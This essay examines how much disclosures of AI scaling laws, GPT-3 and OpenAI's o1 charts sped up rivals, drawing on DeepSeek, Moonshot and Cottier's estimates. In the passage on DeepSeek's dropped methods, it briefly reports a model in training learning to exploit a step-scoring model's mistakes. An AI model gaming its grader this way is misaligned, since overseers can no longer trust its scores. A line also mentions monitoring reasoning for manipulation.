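In training, the extra compute goes into reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. OpenAI has not published its algorithm, but Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the one that DeepSeek uses. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt then gets a score:

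A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct, each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek did this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or more than five million attempts. The reward depended on the final answer and the layout, so nobody had to show the model how to reason.

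Test-time compute is the compute a developer uses to answer each question after training. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists the main ways to use it: drawing several answers, thinking for longer, searching through partial solutions, and checking or ranking the results. A developer pays for training once but for test-time compute on every question.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) included two charts of accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. One plotted accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used in thinking. In both, accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of compute.

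These plots were not scaling laws. Readers could see that the trend was smooth but could not calculate what accuracy a given budget would produce. A straight line on such axes also cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

The announcement did give figures for repeated attempts. o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, 83% when the most common of 64 answers was used, and 93% when a trained scoring program chose among 1,000. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, 64 attempts raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. GPT-4o had not learned to use the extra compute, so the two charts probably describe the same discovery, that reinforcement learning produces a model that benefits from thinking longer.

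Of the four things a competitor can learn from a scaling paper, the charts revealed only that the gains from scaling were predictable. They didn't give the exponents or show how to divide a budget between a bigger model, more reinforcement learning and more thinking. OpenAI's commitment to the approach was obvious anyway, because it put an early version of o1 into ChatGPT the same day.

OpenAI also published chains of thought for several problems but decided to hide the raw ones from users. It cited user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to monitor the model's thinking for signs of manipulation.

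### What was already public

The trade-off between the two kinds of compute had been public for more than three years. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The training used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program plays against itself and searches ahead through possible moves. Jones then varied how much the trained players could search during a match. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

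The experiments took about 500 GPU-hours, which a graduate student could afford. Jones credits Jared Kaplan, by then at Anthropic, with the idea of testing the trade-off, so at least one leading developer had someone who had thought about it by April 2021.

Jones also found that each tenfold increase in compute raised playing strength by about 500 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A toy model that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Jones gives a similar figure. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with ten times the compute wins ten games in eleven, which is a lead of exactly 400 points. In Hex, ten times the compute gave somewhat better odds, nearly 18 to one.

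*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extended the work to Connect Four and Pentago, which had similar exponents. Its reanalysis of Jones's data gives an exponent of about 1.3, which agrees with the 1.25 implied by Jones's 500 points (500/400).

None of this showed that the same would hold for language. A game has clear rules and an exact winner, and AlphaZero can search through legal moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. The evidence on language models came in mid-2024, when Google DeepMind and academic researchers published studies of test-time compute. Guo and colleagues cite one by Brown and others for generating many chains of reasoning and ranking them, and one by Snell and others for guided search. They also cite earlier methods that trained a model on whichever of its own chains of thought had led to correct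 answers.

By the summer of 2024, published work had described a smooth trade-off in games between training and thinking, methods for using test-time compute with language models, and early versions of the training used for reasoning models. No published work had shown that heavy reinforcement learning on a strong language model would make long thinking worthwhile. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in their paper on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, judged that earlier published work had not produced competitive results.

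### What DeepSeek and Moonshot found for themselves

DeepSeek and Moonshot released their papers in the same week of January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 announcement. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its own large model, V3, without first training it on worked examples. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

OpenAI's announcement did not help with the problems DeepSeek had to solve. DeepSeek's first trials, on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, failed. As the answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves and got no more accurate. The same training worked on a model of 32 billion parameters and on sparse models of 230 billion and 671 billion. A team that had stopped after the small trials would have concluded that the method did not work.

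DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods and dropped them. In one, a second model scored each step of the reasoning. The researchers found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was right, and the model being trained learned to exploit the second model's mistakes. The other was a tree search modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs. It stalled because text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and because the model for estimating the value of a half-finished answer was hard to train.

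OpenAI's earlier publications may have made the step-by-step method look more promising than it was. The papers that Guo and colleagues cite for it include one whose first author, Hunter Lightman, later worked on o1. A rival looking for clues about o1 in its builders' earlier papers would have found the method there. If DeepSeek did this, it lost some time because of OpenAI's publications, much as other developers probably wasted some compute because of the 2020 allocation rule.

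Moonshot reached a similar recipe, rewarding correct answers without tree search or step-by-step grading. Du and colleagues treat the length of text the model can handle at once as something to scale up, like data or parameters, because a longer limit leaves more room to think. DeepSeek ran into the same limit. When it raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, accuracy and answer length both jumped.

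Two groups arrived at the same simple method, which is good evidence that it works but weaker evidence that either would have looked for it without o1. Du and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement for the idea of training chains of thought with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's paper compares its models with o1 throughout.

The jump also limits what DeepSeek's own chart can show. OpenAI's plots showed a smooth rise, but DeepSeek's training curve includes a change of settings partway through, and Guo and colleagues did not fit a formula to it. They measured thinking time on problems from 2024 competitions, where the model used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. These measurements describe one model's behavior and do not predict the gains from a larger budget. DeepSeek had reproduced the kind of system OpenAI built without needing the scaling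 law suggested by the charts.

### When DeepSeek began

DeepSeek may have begun the work before o1. In its paper, Guo and colleagues write that they ran experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model, OpenAI-o1". After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version.

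The sentence can mean that the experiments came before o1, or only that the Alibaba model did. DeepSeek says it wanted a starting model that had not been trained on a reasoning model's output. A model released before o1 would meet that condition whenever the experiments took place, so the second reading fits slightly better. On the first reading, DeepSeek had at most six weeks to run the experiments, between the release of the Alibaba model and the announcement of o1. The passage also comes from a version of the paper that DeepSeek finished after April 2025, when it had something to gain from claiming an early start.

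Other details point to serious work after the announcement. The 32-billion-parameter model on which the method first succeeded appears to be Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which came out a week after o1. DeepSeek's main test during the early trials was the AIME, the exam in OpenAI's charts. The choice of exam is only weak evidence, because a team that wanted hard problems with answers a program could check might well have picked the AIME anyway.

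DeepSeek, though, already had a working scoring procedure, GRPO, from a paper on mathematical reasoning that it published in early 2024, more than half a year before o1. It also had people working on reinforcement learning for mathematics and a large model due at the end of the year. It could therefore have started after the announcement and finished within four months. The final training runs took only about 12 days.

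The runs were also cheap. Guo and colleagues put the reinforcement learning and the preparation of its data at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about a fortieth of what Rethink Priorities estimates GPT-3's final training run cost. The $294,000 excludes the failed trials and V3 itself, which DeepSeek would have built anyway. DeepSeek's managers needed much less confidence to approve the runs than Google's managers needed in 2020 to approve a model like GPT-3, because they could use a pilot on a model of about 30 billion parameters to decide whether to go on.

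### What hiding the reasoning protected

Hiding o1's chains of thought didn't stop DeepSeek from producing its own, because its model developed long reasoning when rewarded for correct answers. It probably did stop DeepSeek from using a cheaper method, training a model to imitate o1's reasoning. DeepSeek later used imitation to train smaller models on 800,000 examples, about three-quarters of them worked reasoning from its own model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, while one of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead solved 47.0%.

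A rival with o1's raw reasoning could have built a good small model without learning how OpenAI trained the large one. DeepSeek gave everyone that option four months later by publishing its model.

DeepSeek's work was not fully independent of OpenAI's on this point either. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up some of those models' knowledge. The pages date from July 2024 or earlier, so they can't have included o1's output, but they could have included older models' step-by-step solutions.

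### Google, Anthropic and Alibaba

The evidence that another company was pursuing the same approach is strongest for Google. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had suggested before o1 appeared that AI would combine the strengths of systems like AlphaGo with those of large language models. Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024. The Decoder's reporter thought its training was probably similar to o1's, which is a reasonable guess, but Google had not described the method. Hassabis's remark is evidence of an intention that predates o1, and the mid-2024 studies show that Google DeepMind's researchers were measuring test-time compute. Neither shows that Google had seen accuracy rise smoothly with reinforcement learning.

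The idea was common among the large developers, at least as an ambition. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, introducing its interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, called combining language models with AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail" for many of them. An investor's introduction to a podcast tends to flatter the guests, but it would be odd to describe the goal that way if only OpenAI had been pursuing it.

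The only evidence about Anthropic is hearsay, reported by Epoch AI, that the company reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. That is hardly enough time to build the training software, let alone discover the method, so if the story is true, Anthropic must already have had most of the parts. It could also have heard about the project earlier, since some of its staff used to work with people at OpenAI. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real lag longer than the public one.

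Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all followed OpenAI with reasoning models within a few months. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview before the end of 2024, but DeepSeek and Moonshot were the ones that explained how they had built their models.

### The formulas came last

Scaling laws for this kind of training were published later than the models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, on mathematical reasoning, came out in September 2025, a year after OpenAI's charts and eight months after the recipes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* followed in October.

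Both studies grew out of the pretraining literature. The September paper cites OpenAI's 2020 laws, the two 2024 studies that explained why DeepMind got a different answer, and the survey by Li and colleagues. The October paper cites DeepSeek's and Moonshot's papers, and its researchers thank Sneha Kudugunta, who co-wrote that survey, for discussions of pretraining and scaling laws. They had the recipe, the earlier formulas and the money for the experiments, so they were not rediscovering from scratch what OpenAI knew in 2024.

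In 2026, researchers were still looking for a good unit to measure the effect of test-time compute. Unlike loss, scores on open-ended tasks do not mean the same thing at every scale, because going from 80% to 90% may be much harder than going from 20% to 30%. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes putting such tasks on the Elo scale, where making independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, as in the toy model from the Hex study. An AI agent that gains fewer points per tenfold increase is using its extra tokens less efficiently than repeated independent attempts would. This baseline also gives a rule for dividing a fixed budget, comparable to DeepMind's rule for parameters and tokens. EdgeBench, a study from about the same time, fits an S-shaped curve to agents' scores against the logarithm of working time.

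Developers may have had private formulas long before this. OpenAI must have had the numbers behind its charts, and a company that trains reasoning models repeatedly has every reason to fit a curve to the results. But DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models when no such law was public. The formula for language-model pretraining came four months before the expensive model, whereas the formula for reasoning models came last, after the working system and then the recipe. This suggests that a published law is not what rivals need most.

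### Was it about to be found anyway?

The five conditions for inferring that a disclosure told rivals little give a mixed answer here.

DeepSeek and Moonshot matched the general behaviour of o1, using methods that closely resembled each other. OpenAI has not published its method, so nobody outside the company can say how similar it is to theirs.

Both papers cite the announcement, so the reproductions were not independent of it. The recipe was still a rediscovery, because there was no published method to copy.

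Google had already stated the goal and was measuring test-time compute, and DeepSeek had the algorithm, but no dated evidence shows that either had a model like o1 before September 2024.

The o1 announcement probably changed competitors' beliefs most. The results on ordinary models were discouraging, since giving GPT-4o 64 attempts barely improved its score, and DeepSeek's own small models had failed. Seeing o1 gave competitors a reason to try again with a bigger model.

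The public delay was short, at three to four months for Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

A short delay fits both explanations. Rivals could have finished soon after OpenAI because they had already done most of the work, or because the announcement redirected them to a simple method with cheap final runs. Epoch AI gives an example in which outsiders clearly did work from a sketch. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program for predicting protein structures, won a competition in late 2020, and DeepMind described its design only in outline. Within seven months, an academic group that knew roughly what kind of network to use, but not the training details, had built a program that came fairly close.

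How close together the releases came is more informative than how long they took. Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot all released reasoning models between the announcement and the end of January. If they had been approaching the result independently, we might expect one or two to have reached it before OpenAI, or a year after it, so the timing looks like a response to a common signal. The spread of strong starting models in 2024 may also explain some of the timing, because DeepSeek's trials suggest that the method works only on a strong enough model. But the richest developers had owned strong models since 2023, and DeepSeek's 230-billion-parameter model dates from the spring of 2024, so the starting model alone does not explain why nobody released a reasoning model before September.

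The evidence can't show that the charts alone changed any competitor's plans. On the day the charts appeared, anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could try o1-preview, and OpenAI had published several of its chains of thought. Watching the model work through a hard problem would probably have persuaded a rival's engineers more than a line on a logarithmic chart. The charts added a reason to think that the improvement would continue if rivals spent more.

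## The cases compared: how much earlier did rivals know?

A parallel discovery suggests that rivals learned little from a paper, but only if five conditions hold. This table shows whether each disclosure meets them. A "rich rival" is a developer that could have paid to use the result.

| Disclosure | Did others find the same thing? | Did they work separately? | Did a rich rival already have it? | Did that rival act on it? | Would the wait have been short? |
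|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law in data (Baidu, 2017) | Yes: Bell Labs fitted such a curve in 1993 | Yes, though both drew on the same theory | Partly: Google had a curve for images but read it as logarithmic | No: nobody built a giant language model because of it | Yes: Google's curve was already public |
| Joint law in size and data (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019; OpenAI, 2020) | Nearly: same inputs, different formulas | Probably, though both had read Baidu | No sign of it at Google | No: the academics who had it could not pay for a large model | Yes: the papers came four months apart |
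| Law in compute, with a budget rule (OpenAI, 2020) | Partly: Komatsuzaki had a rule from three small models | Yes: Komatsuzaki published first | Probably not: memory limits set the size of Google's Meena | Partly: DeepMind had started scaling, with a recruit from OpenAI | Unclear: six months, by one estimate |
| Corrected budget rule (DeepMind, 2022) | Partly: Komatsuzaki had proposed a constant ratio | Probably: DeepMind does not cite Komatsuzaki | Unclear: OpenAI may have, but PaLM shows no sign that Google did | Unclear: OpenAI reportedly planned a GPT-4 not much larger than GPT-3 | Unclear: nobody else published a correction in 26 months |
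| Refits of that rule (Google, DeepSeek and Meta, 2023–2024) | Yes: all got close to a square-root rule | No: all followed DeepMind's approach | No sign of it before DeepMind's paper | Only afterwards: Google and Meta sized models from their own fits | Unclear: nobody is known to have refitted without the paper |
| Accuracy rising with compute in reasoning models (OpenAI, 2024) | Probably: DeepSeek and Moonshot got similar behaviour | No: both cite OpenAI's announcement | Partly: Google and DeepSeek had many of the parts | No dated sign before the announcement | Probably: rivals followed within four months, after seeing o1 |

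The scaling law for data is the best documented. Bell Labs, Microsoft, Google and Baidu all published curves of accuracy or error against the amount of training data between 1993 and 2017, and two of the four fitted a power law. If Baidu had kept its study private, people would still have known that more data helps, though less precisely and for fewer kinds of network.

Nobody seems to have published a scaling law in compute for language models before OpenAI did, and the closest thing to its budget rule was Komatsuzaki's. There is even less evidence of rivals' willingness to spend. Geoffrey Irving's recollection that DeepMind began scaling up before GPT-3 is the only direct sign that any developer outside OpenAI was preparing a similar model.

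*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the scaling laws as a line of work in which each group added to the last. The paper came from Anthropic, and its co-authors include Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who had worked on OpenAI's papers. The first findings in its account match Baidu's, the next match Rosenfeld's, and OpenAI's come third. The account is believable because OpenAI's former researchers had little to gain by sharing the credit, and it weakens any claim that the groups were independent.

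### How Cottier estimated the delay

The case studies that Rethink Priorities published in 2022 are the fullest attempt to measure the delay. Ben Cottier wrote them, covering GPT-3 and eight other language models. He spent about 500 hours on the research, mostly between April and August that year, and interviewed or emailed about 30 people. About 17 of them had worked on large language models and the rest on AI governance. Cottier counted a model as GPT-3-like if it predicted text, used all its parameters on every token and took at least 10²³ operations to train. Seven of the nine were also about as capable as GPT-3 or better, and the other two were clearly worse.

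Cottier asked how each developer had obtained its model. A developer could download a published model, copy one from its description, make small changes to a known method, or reach the same result independently, which Cottier calls multiple discovery. Until May 2022, nearly every developer had made small changes to a known method. Cottier concluded that multiple discovery had played no significant part.

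There was some evidence for multiple discovery. OpenAI's scaling paper came out four months before GPT-3. Cottier thought this was just long enough for a laboratory that had already trained GPT-2-sized models to prepare, train, evaluate and publish a much larger one. DeepMind had reportedly begun work on one. OpenAI's staff also feared that a competitor would publish first. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study of how AI developers release their work, Shevlane interviewed a senior OpenAI employee who recalled "white-knuckling it" while GPT-3 waited for publication, because a competitor's paper would have been so damaging.

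No developer announced a model comparable to GPT-3 until the South Korean company Naver presented HyperClova a year later. Cottier judged that a year was more than enough time to build one, so most comparable projects probably started after GPT-3 came out. Cottier thought it less than 50% likely that a rival had a similar model ready in May 2020 and held it back to avoid looking second. Such a rival would probably have improved its model and published within six months, Cottier argued, and nobody did. But DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and didn't announce it for a year, so six months without an announcement doesn't show that rivals had no such model.

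### Eleven months early

To estimate the delay, Cottier first asked when people following the field in early 2020 would have expected a model with GPT-3's training compute. Three methods produced very different dates.

| Basis of the estimate | How early GPT-3 came | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| Upper range of that growth | 2 months | 50% |
| One researcher's remark | 12 months | 20% |

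The figure of 25 months is a weighted average from five trend lines, which put GPT-3 between 9 and 75 months early. Without the 75-month line, the average would be about 19 months. For the figure of 2 months, Cottier noted that the biggest language models often use ten times as much compute as the trend predicts, and looked up when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was July 2020. The remark came from a researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who thought GPT-3 had "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier".

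The weighted average is 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 that excludes two of the three figures used to calculate the average. Cottier acknowledged that the interval should probably be wider, since both estimates from compute use the same data. GPT-3 was clearly ahead of the average trend but barely early compared with the most expensive models, so the weighted average depends heavily on which comparison gets more weight. Cottier attributed the surprise to OpenAI's willingness to spend more than others.

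Cottier then lowered the estimate from 11 months to 6, because Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, had not found GPT-3 surprising, only "impressive from an engineering point of view", and because the trends did not fully reflect the growing interest in language models since 2018. Cottier also widened the interval to between 1 and 18 months, citing "almost no knowledge" of what Google and DeepMind had planned.

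This six-month figure is Cottier's estimate of how much GPT-3 sped up scaling work at Google and DeepMind. Cottier says the same number is also the estimate of how long anyone would have taken to find either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws if OpenAI had published neither paper. So the figure doesn't separately measure what rivals learned from the scaling paper. Cottier also could not tell whether the speed-up came from insider knowledge, the publication of GPT-3, or the hype that followed.

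There is little testimony. Irving is the source for DeepMind and Turc for Google, and Turc's comments suggested a smaller effect. The figure of a year came from an anonymous researcher, who gave it in passing. Rethink Priorities warns that many of the study's main conclusions rest on logical argument and intuition, with little hard evidence. Six months is best read as an informed guess that the delay was longer than a few weeks and probably shorter than two years.

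Cottier's conclusion that Google and DeepMind lacked the insight rather than the means has better support. Google's Meena had already passed Cottier's threshold of 10²³ operations before GPT-3 appeared. The technical details in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper would have saved such a company little. Cottier estimates that publishing all of a model's training settings saves about 8% of the compute needed to copy it (range 1% to 20%). Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up rivals, ahead of donated compute and free software.

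### A model of the wait

A simple calculation shows what an average delay of six months would involve. Suppose that several rivals are looking for a result and that each has a constant chance per month of finding it. Adding those chances gives a combined rate, r. If nobody publishes, the chance that the first discovery takes longer than t months is

P(wait > t) = e^(−rt)

Keeping one paper private delays rivals by 1/r on average. If the average delay is 6 months, r is 1/6 per month, and the chance of a delay longer than 18 months is e^−3, or about 5%.

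| Average wait | Median wait | Chance of more than 6 months | Chance of more than 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.1 months | 14% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 37% | 5% |
| 12 months | 8.3 months | 61% | 22% |
| 17 months | 11.8 months | 70% | 35% |

The 5% figure matches the top of Cottier's interval, though this may be luck, because Cottier did not use this model. The bottom of the interval doesn't match. With an average of six months, the model implies a 15% chance that somebody finds the result within a month, while Cottier's interval implies about 5%.

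The first rival to find a result will also, on average, find it sooner than any particular rival would. Suppose there are three, and each would take 18 months on average by itself. Their combined rate is 3/18 per month, so the first discovery comes after six months on average. The other two learn the result then if the discoverer publishes it. If all three keep quiet, a given rival waits 18 months on average, and the last of them waits 33. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI still published most of their methods in 2020, so six months was the more realistic figure then. OpenAI left even GPT-4's size out of its 2023 report, so one paper may now save a particular rival considerably more time.

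The rate was probably not constant. It rises as computing gets cheaper and more people join the field, which makes long waits rarer. Uncertainty about the rate makes them more likely. Suppose rivals were equally likely to be close to the result, with an average wait of two months, or far from it, with an average of ten. The overall average is still six months, but the chance of waiting more than 18 months rises from 5% to about 8%. A laboratory that expects an average wait of six months should therefore still take a delay of two years seriously.

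Rosenfeld's group published 22 months after Baidu, OpenAI published 4 months after Rosenfeld's group, and DeepMind published 26 months after OpenAI. The average gap is about 17 months, nearly three times Cottier's estimate, but it is not a reliable measure of r. The model requires the time a discovery would have taken without the earlier paper, and in all three cases the later group had read earlier work in the series.

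The 22 months may therefore understate the wait, because Rosenfeld and colleagues set out to improve on Baidu's study, and without it they might have taken longer or never asked the question. The 4 months mostly measure how long OpenAI took to publish, since its researchers wrote that they had finished their work before Rosenfeld's paper appeared. The 26 months could be too high or too low, because DeepMind got its question from OpenAI's paper, but that paper also made the question look settled.

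The three gaps also end in three different results, whereas the model applies to repeated discoveries of the same result. Even if the gaps were usable, three would be too few to estimate the average wait precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7 months to 7 years.

No model is needed to estimate how long rivals would have waited for the joint law, because Rosenfeld's formula was public before OpenAI's. If OpenAI had withheld its version, a careful reader would have lacked only the measurements at larger scale. The compute law has no comparable parallel discovery, so the wait for it can only be guessed.

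### What GPT-3 showed that the formula could not

Rivals could use OpenAI's formula to predict the loss of a model of GPT-3's size, but not what the model could do. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Loss fell smoothly across these sizes, and someone who tested only the small models would have seen no sign that the largest could add.

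In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls knowing the scaling papers but thinking that recent models, including Google's Meena and T5, suggested that the curves had started to bend. Gwern expected that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. Despite having known the formula for months, Gwern was convinced only after seeing GPT-3. This is only one reader, but Gwern had nothing to gain by admitting the mistake, and the account separates the influence of the published formula from that of the model unusually well.

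The GPT-3 paper also drew little attention at first. Gwern complained at the time that researchers had shown "remarkably little interest" in it. According to Cottier, who drew on Shevlane's research, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak for more than six weeks. They peaked in the week of 19 July, after people with access to the model had begun posting examples of what it could do, and the posts that drew the most attention showed it writing software. These figures measure public interest, so they don't rule out that a research manager at Google read the paper in May. Still, they suggest that even a paper describing a working system persuades fewer people than the system does.

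OpenAI had deliberately kept the announcement quiet. The GPT-3 paper dwelt on the model's weaknesses, and no blog post accompanied it. OpenAI also delayed the paper, partly to avoid speeding up progress towards much more powerful AI, although the senior employee whom Shevlane interviewed dismissed the delay, saying "it's months, it doesn't really count". Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper, and that OpenAI could have published four months sooner than it did. If rivals were still six months away when it published, they would have been about ten months away at that earlier date.

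If that guess is right, GPT-3 already existed when the scaling paper came out in January 2020. At least some people at OpenAI would have had a model that could help answer the question the paper left open, whether lower loss makes a model more useful. Competitors had no way to know that OpenAI had already run a test of its own formula.

### Would others have scaled anyway?

The growth in model sizes before GPT-3 supports the view that others would have reached its size without OpenAI's papers. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia announced a language model with 8.3 billion that August, Google one with 11 billion in October, and Microsoft one with 17 billion the following February, an elevenfold increase in a year. At that pace, someone would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, about eight months after GPT-3 appeared.

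Even without a theory of scaling, the companies had reasons to build big models. Shevlane reports that Google gave free computing to people who were trying to reproduce GPT-2, because a popular model trained on Google's chips was good advertising for the chips. Nvidia published the code for its own large model, which made it easier for others to train such models on Nvidia's chips.

But the extrapolation assumes that somebody would have kept paying for each step, and the next step was by far the most expensive. Gwern concluded from several of the same models that the returns were flattening. Google's two large runs after Meena each used less compute than Meena. Model sizes would probably have kept rising without OpenAI, but a smooth trend across four announcements is poor evidence about when a cautious company would have spent ten times as much.

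Researchers also often claim that somebody else would do it, and the case of GPT-2 partly tested this. OpenAI withheld the largest version in February 2019, and an assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough compute could reproduce the results within a month or two. In June a German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced that he had done it, after about 200 hours of work and using roughly $43,000 of computing from Google. His model turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's. In August two graduate students at Brown University released one roughly as good as OpenAI's.

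People who already knew that GPT-2 existed took about six months to copy it. OpenAI had published the code for the model's structure, which Leahy put at 80% of what he needed. He also said that the secrecy had attracted him, because making something off limits makes it "more enticing". Meta took 23 months to publish a deliberate copy of GPT-3, which cost far more to train than GPT-2. Both waits began with an announcement, so they measure how quickly people can copy a known success, not how long anyone would have taken to try it unprompted.

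### Public and ignored

Others argue that the scaling laws were public for years and that people ignored them until a model confirmed them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, described the change in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "Scaling laws, GPT-3, and suddenly everyone realized we should scale". He named both the laws and the model there, but he also said that reading an essay about what AI will do is "incomparable" to seeing an AI do it. He was arguing for releasing AI systems to the public when he said this and did not mention GPT-3, but the point applies to it directly.

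Baidu is the strongest evidence for this view because its paper came out 29 months before GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues list the models of at least 100 billion parameters that developers announced after GPT-3. The announcements spike about a year after GPT-3, and the list includes Baidu's Ernie 3.0 Titan. Baidu had already measured the curve, but it announced a model of that size only after a competitor had shown what one could do.

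The argument is much weaker for OpenAI's scaling paper. GPT-3 came out only four months later, which was barely enough time for rivals to train a large model even if they fully believed the paper's results. We therefore can't conclude that they ignored its scaling law for compute.

Gwern's essay also shows how people can take this view too far. Gwern predicted that few organisations would change their research plans because of GPT-3, and that an arms race was unlikely. But developers in China, South Korea, Israel, Britain and the United States contributed to the spike that Ganguli and colleagues found. They attribute the spike to economic incentives and the prestige of announcing such a model, either of which could motivate a company that had no settled opinion about scaling.

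### Whether the papers supplied the conviction

Some people credit the formulas themselves. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) calls scaling laws "a major driving factor" in the surge of research and investment in language models. It cites Ganguli and colleagues for this, so the two are not independent sources. It also counts the GPT-3 paper among the scaling-law results, along with OpenAI's paper of January 2020 and DeepMind's of 2022, so its claim leaves unclear whether people were persuaded by the formulas or by GPT-3 itself.

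Ganguli and colleagues explain how a scaling law could make spending easier to justify inside a large institution. Most research has an unknown cost and an unknown return. A scaling law makes the cost predictable, and the return too if some valuable ability improves smoothly as the loss falls. Sutskever made a similar point to Patel, calling scaling "a very low-risk way of investing your resources" and adding that companies love it.

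The mechanism is plausible, but it works just as well with a scaling curve that a company measures privately. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* reports that OpenAI forecast a key measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of the final model's resources. A company that can afford the large model can afford such a test. A published law gives it a reason to run the test, and perhaps gives its research team an outside authority to cite to managers.

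OpenAI is the clearest case of a scaling formula changing a budget. Anthropic writes in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that several of its future founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter. In 2019, it says, members of the group made the idea precise by developing scaling laws, and then led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". Anthropic is describing its own founders' achievements, so it has an interest in making the story tidy, but the account fits the scaling paper's list of authors. If Cottier is right that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, though, the team must have relied on the curves before the scaling work was finished.

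The scaling laws helped OpenAI decide to train GPT-3, and GPT-3 then influenced OpenAI's rivals. Keeping the scaling paper private would have changed neither step, because OpenAI's managers already had the curves. Rivals would have lost the fitted exponents and the budget rule, which was wrong anyway, but they would still have seen GPT-3 in May 2020. They would have lost much more if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 private as well.

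Anthropic's later conduct suggests that its founders think both channels work. The company wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It also tries to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not begin deploying it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company that sells AI models also benefits commercially from keeping its methods secret, so the policy is only moderate evidence of what Anthropic's founders learned from publishing in 2020.
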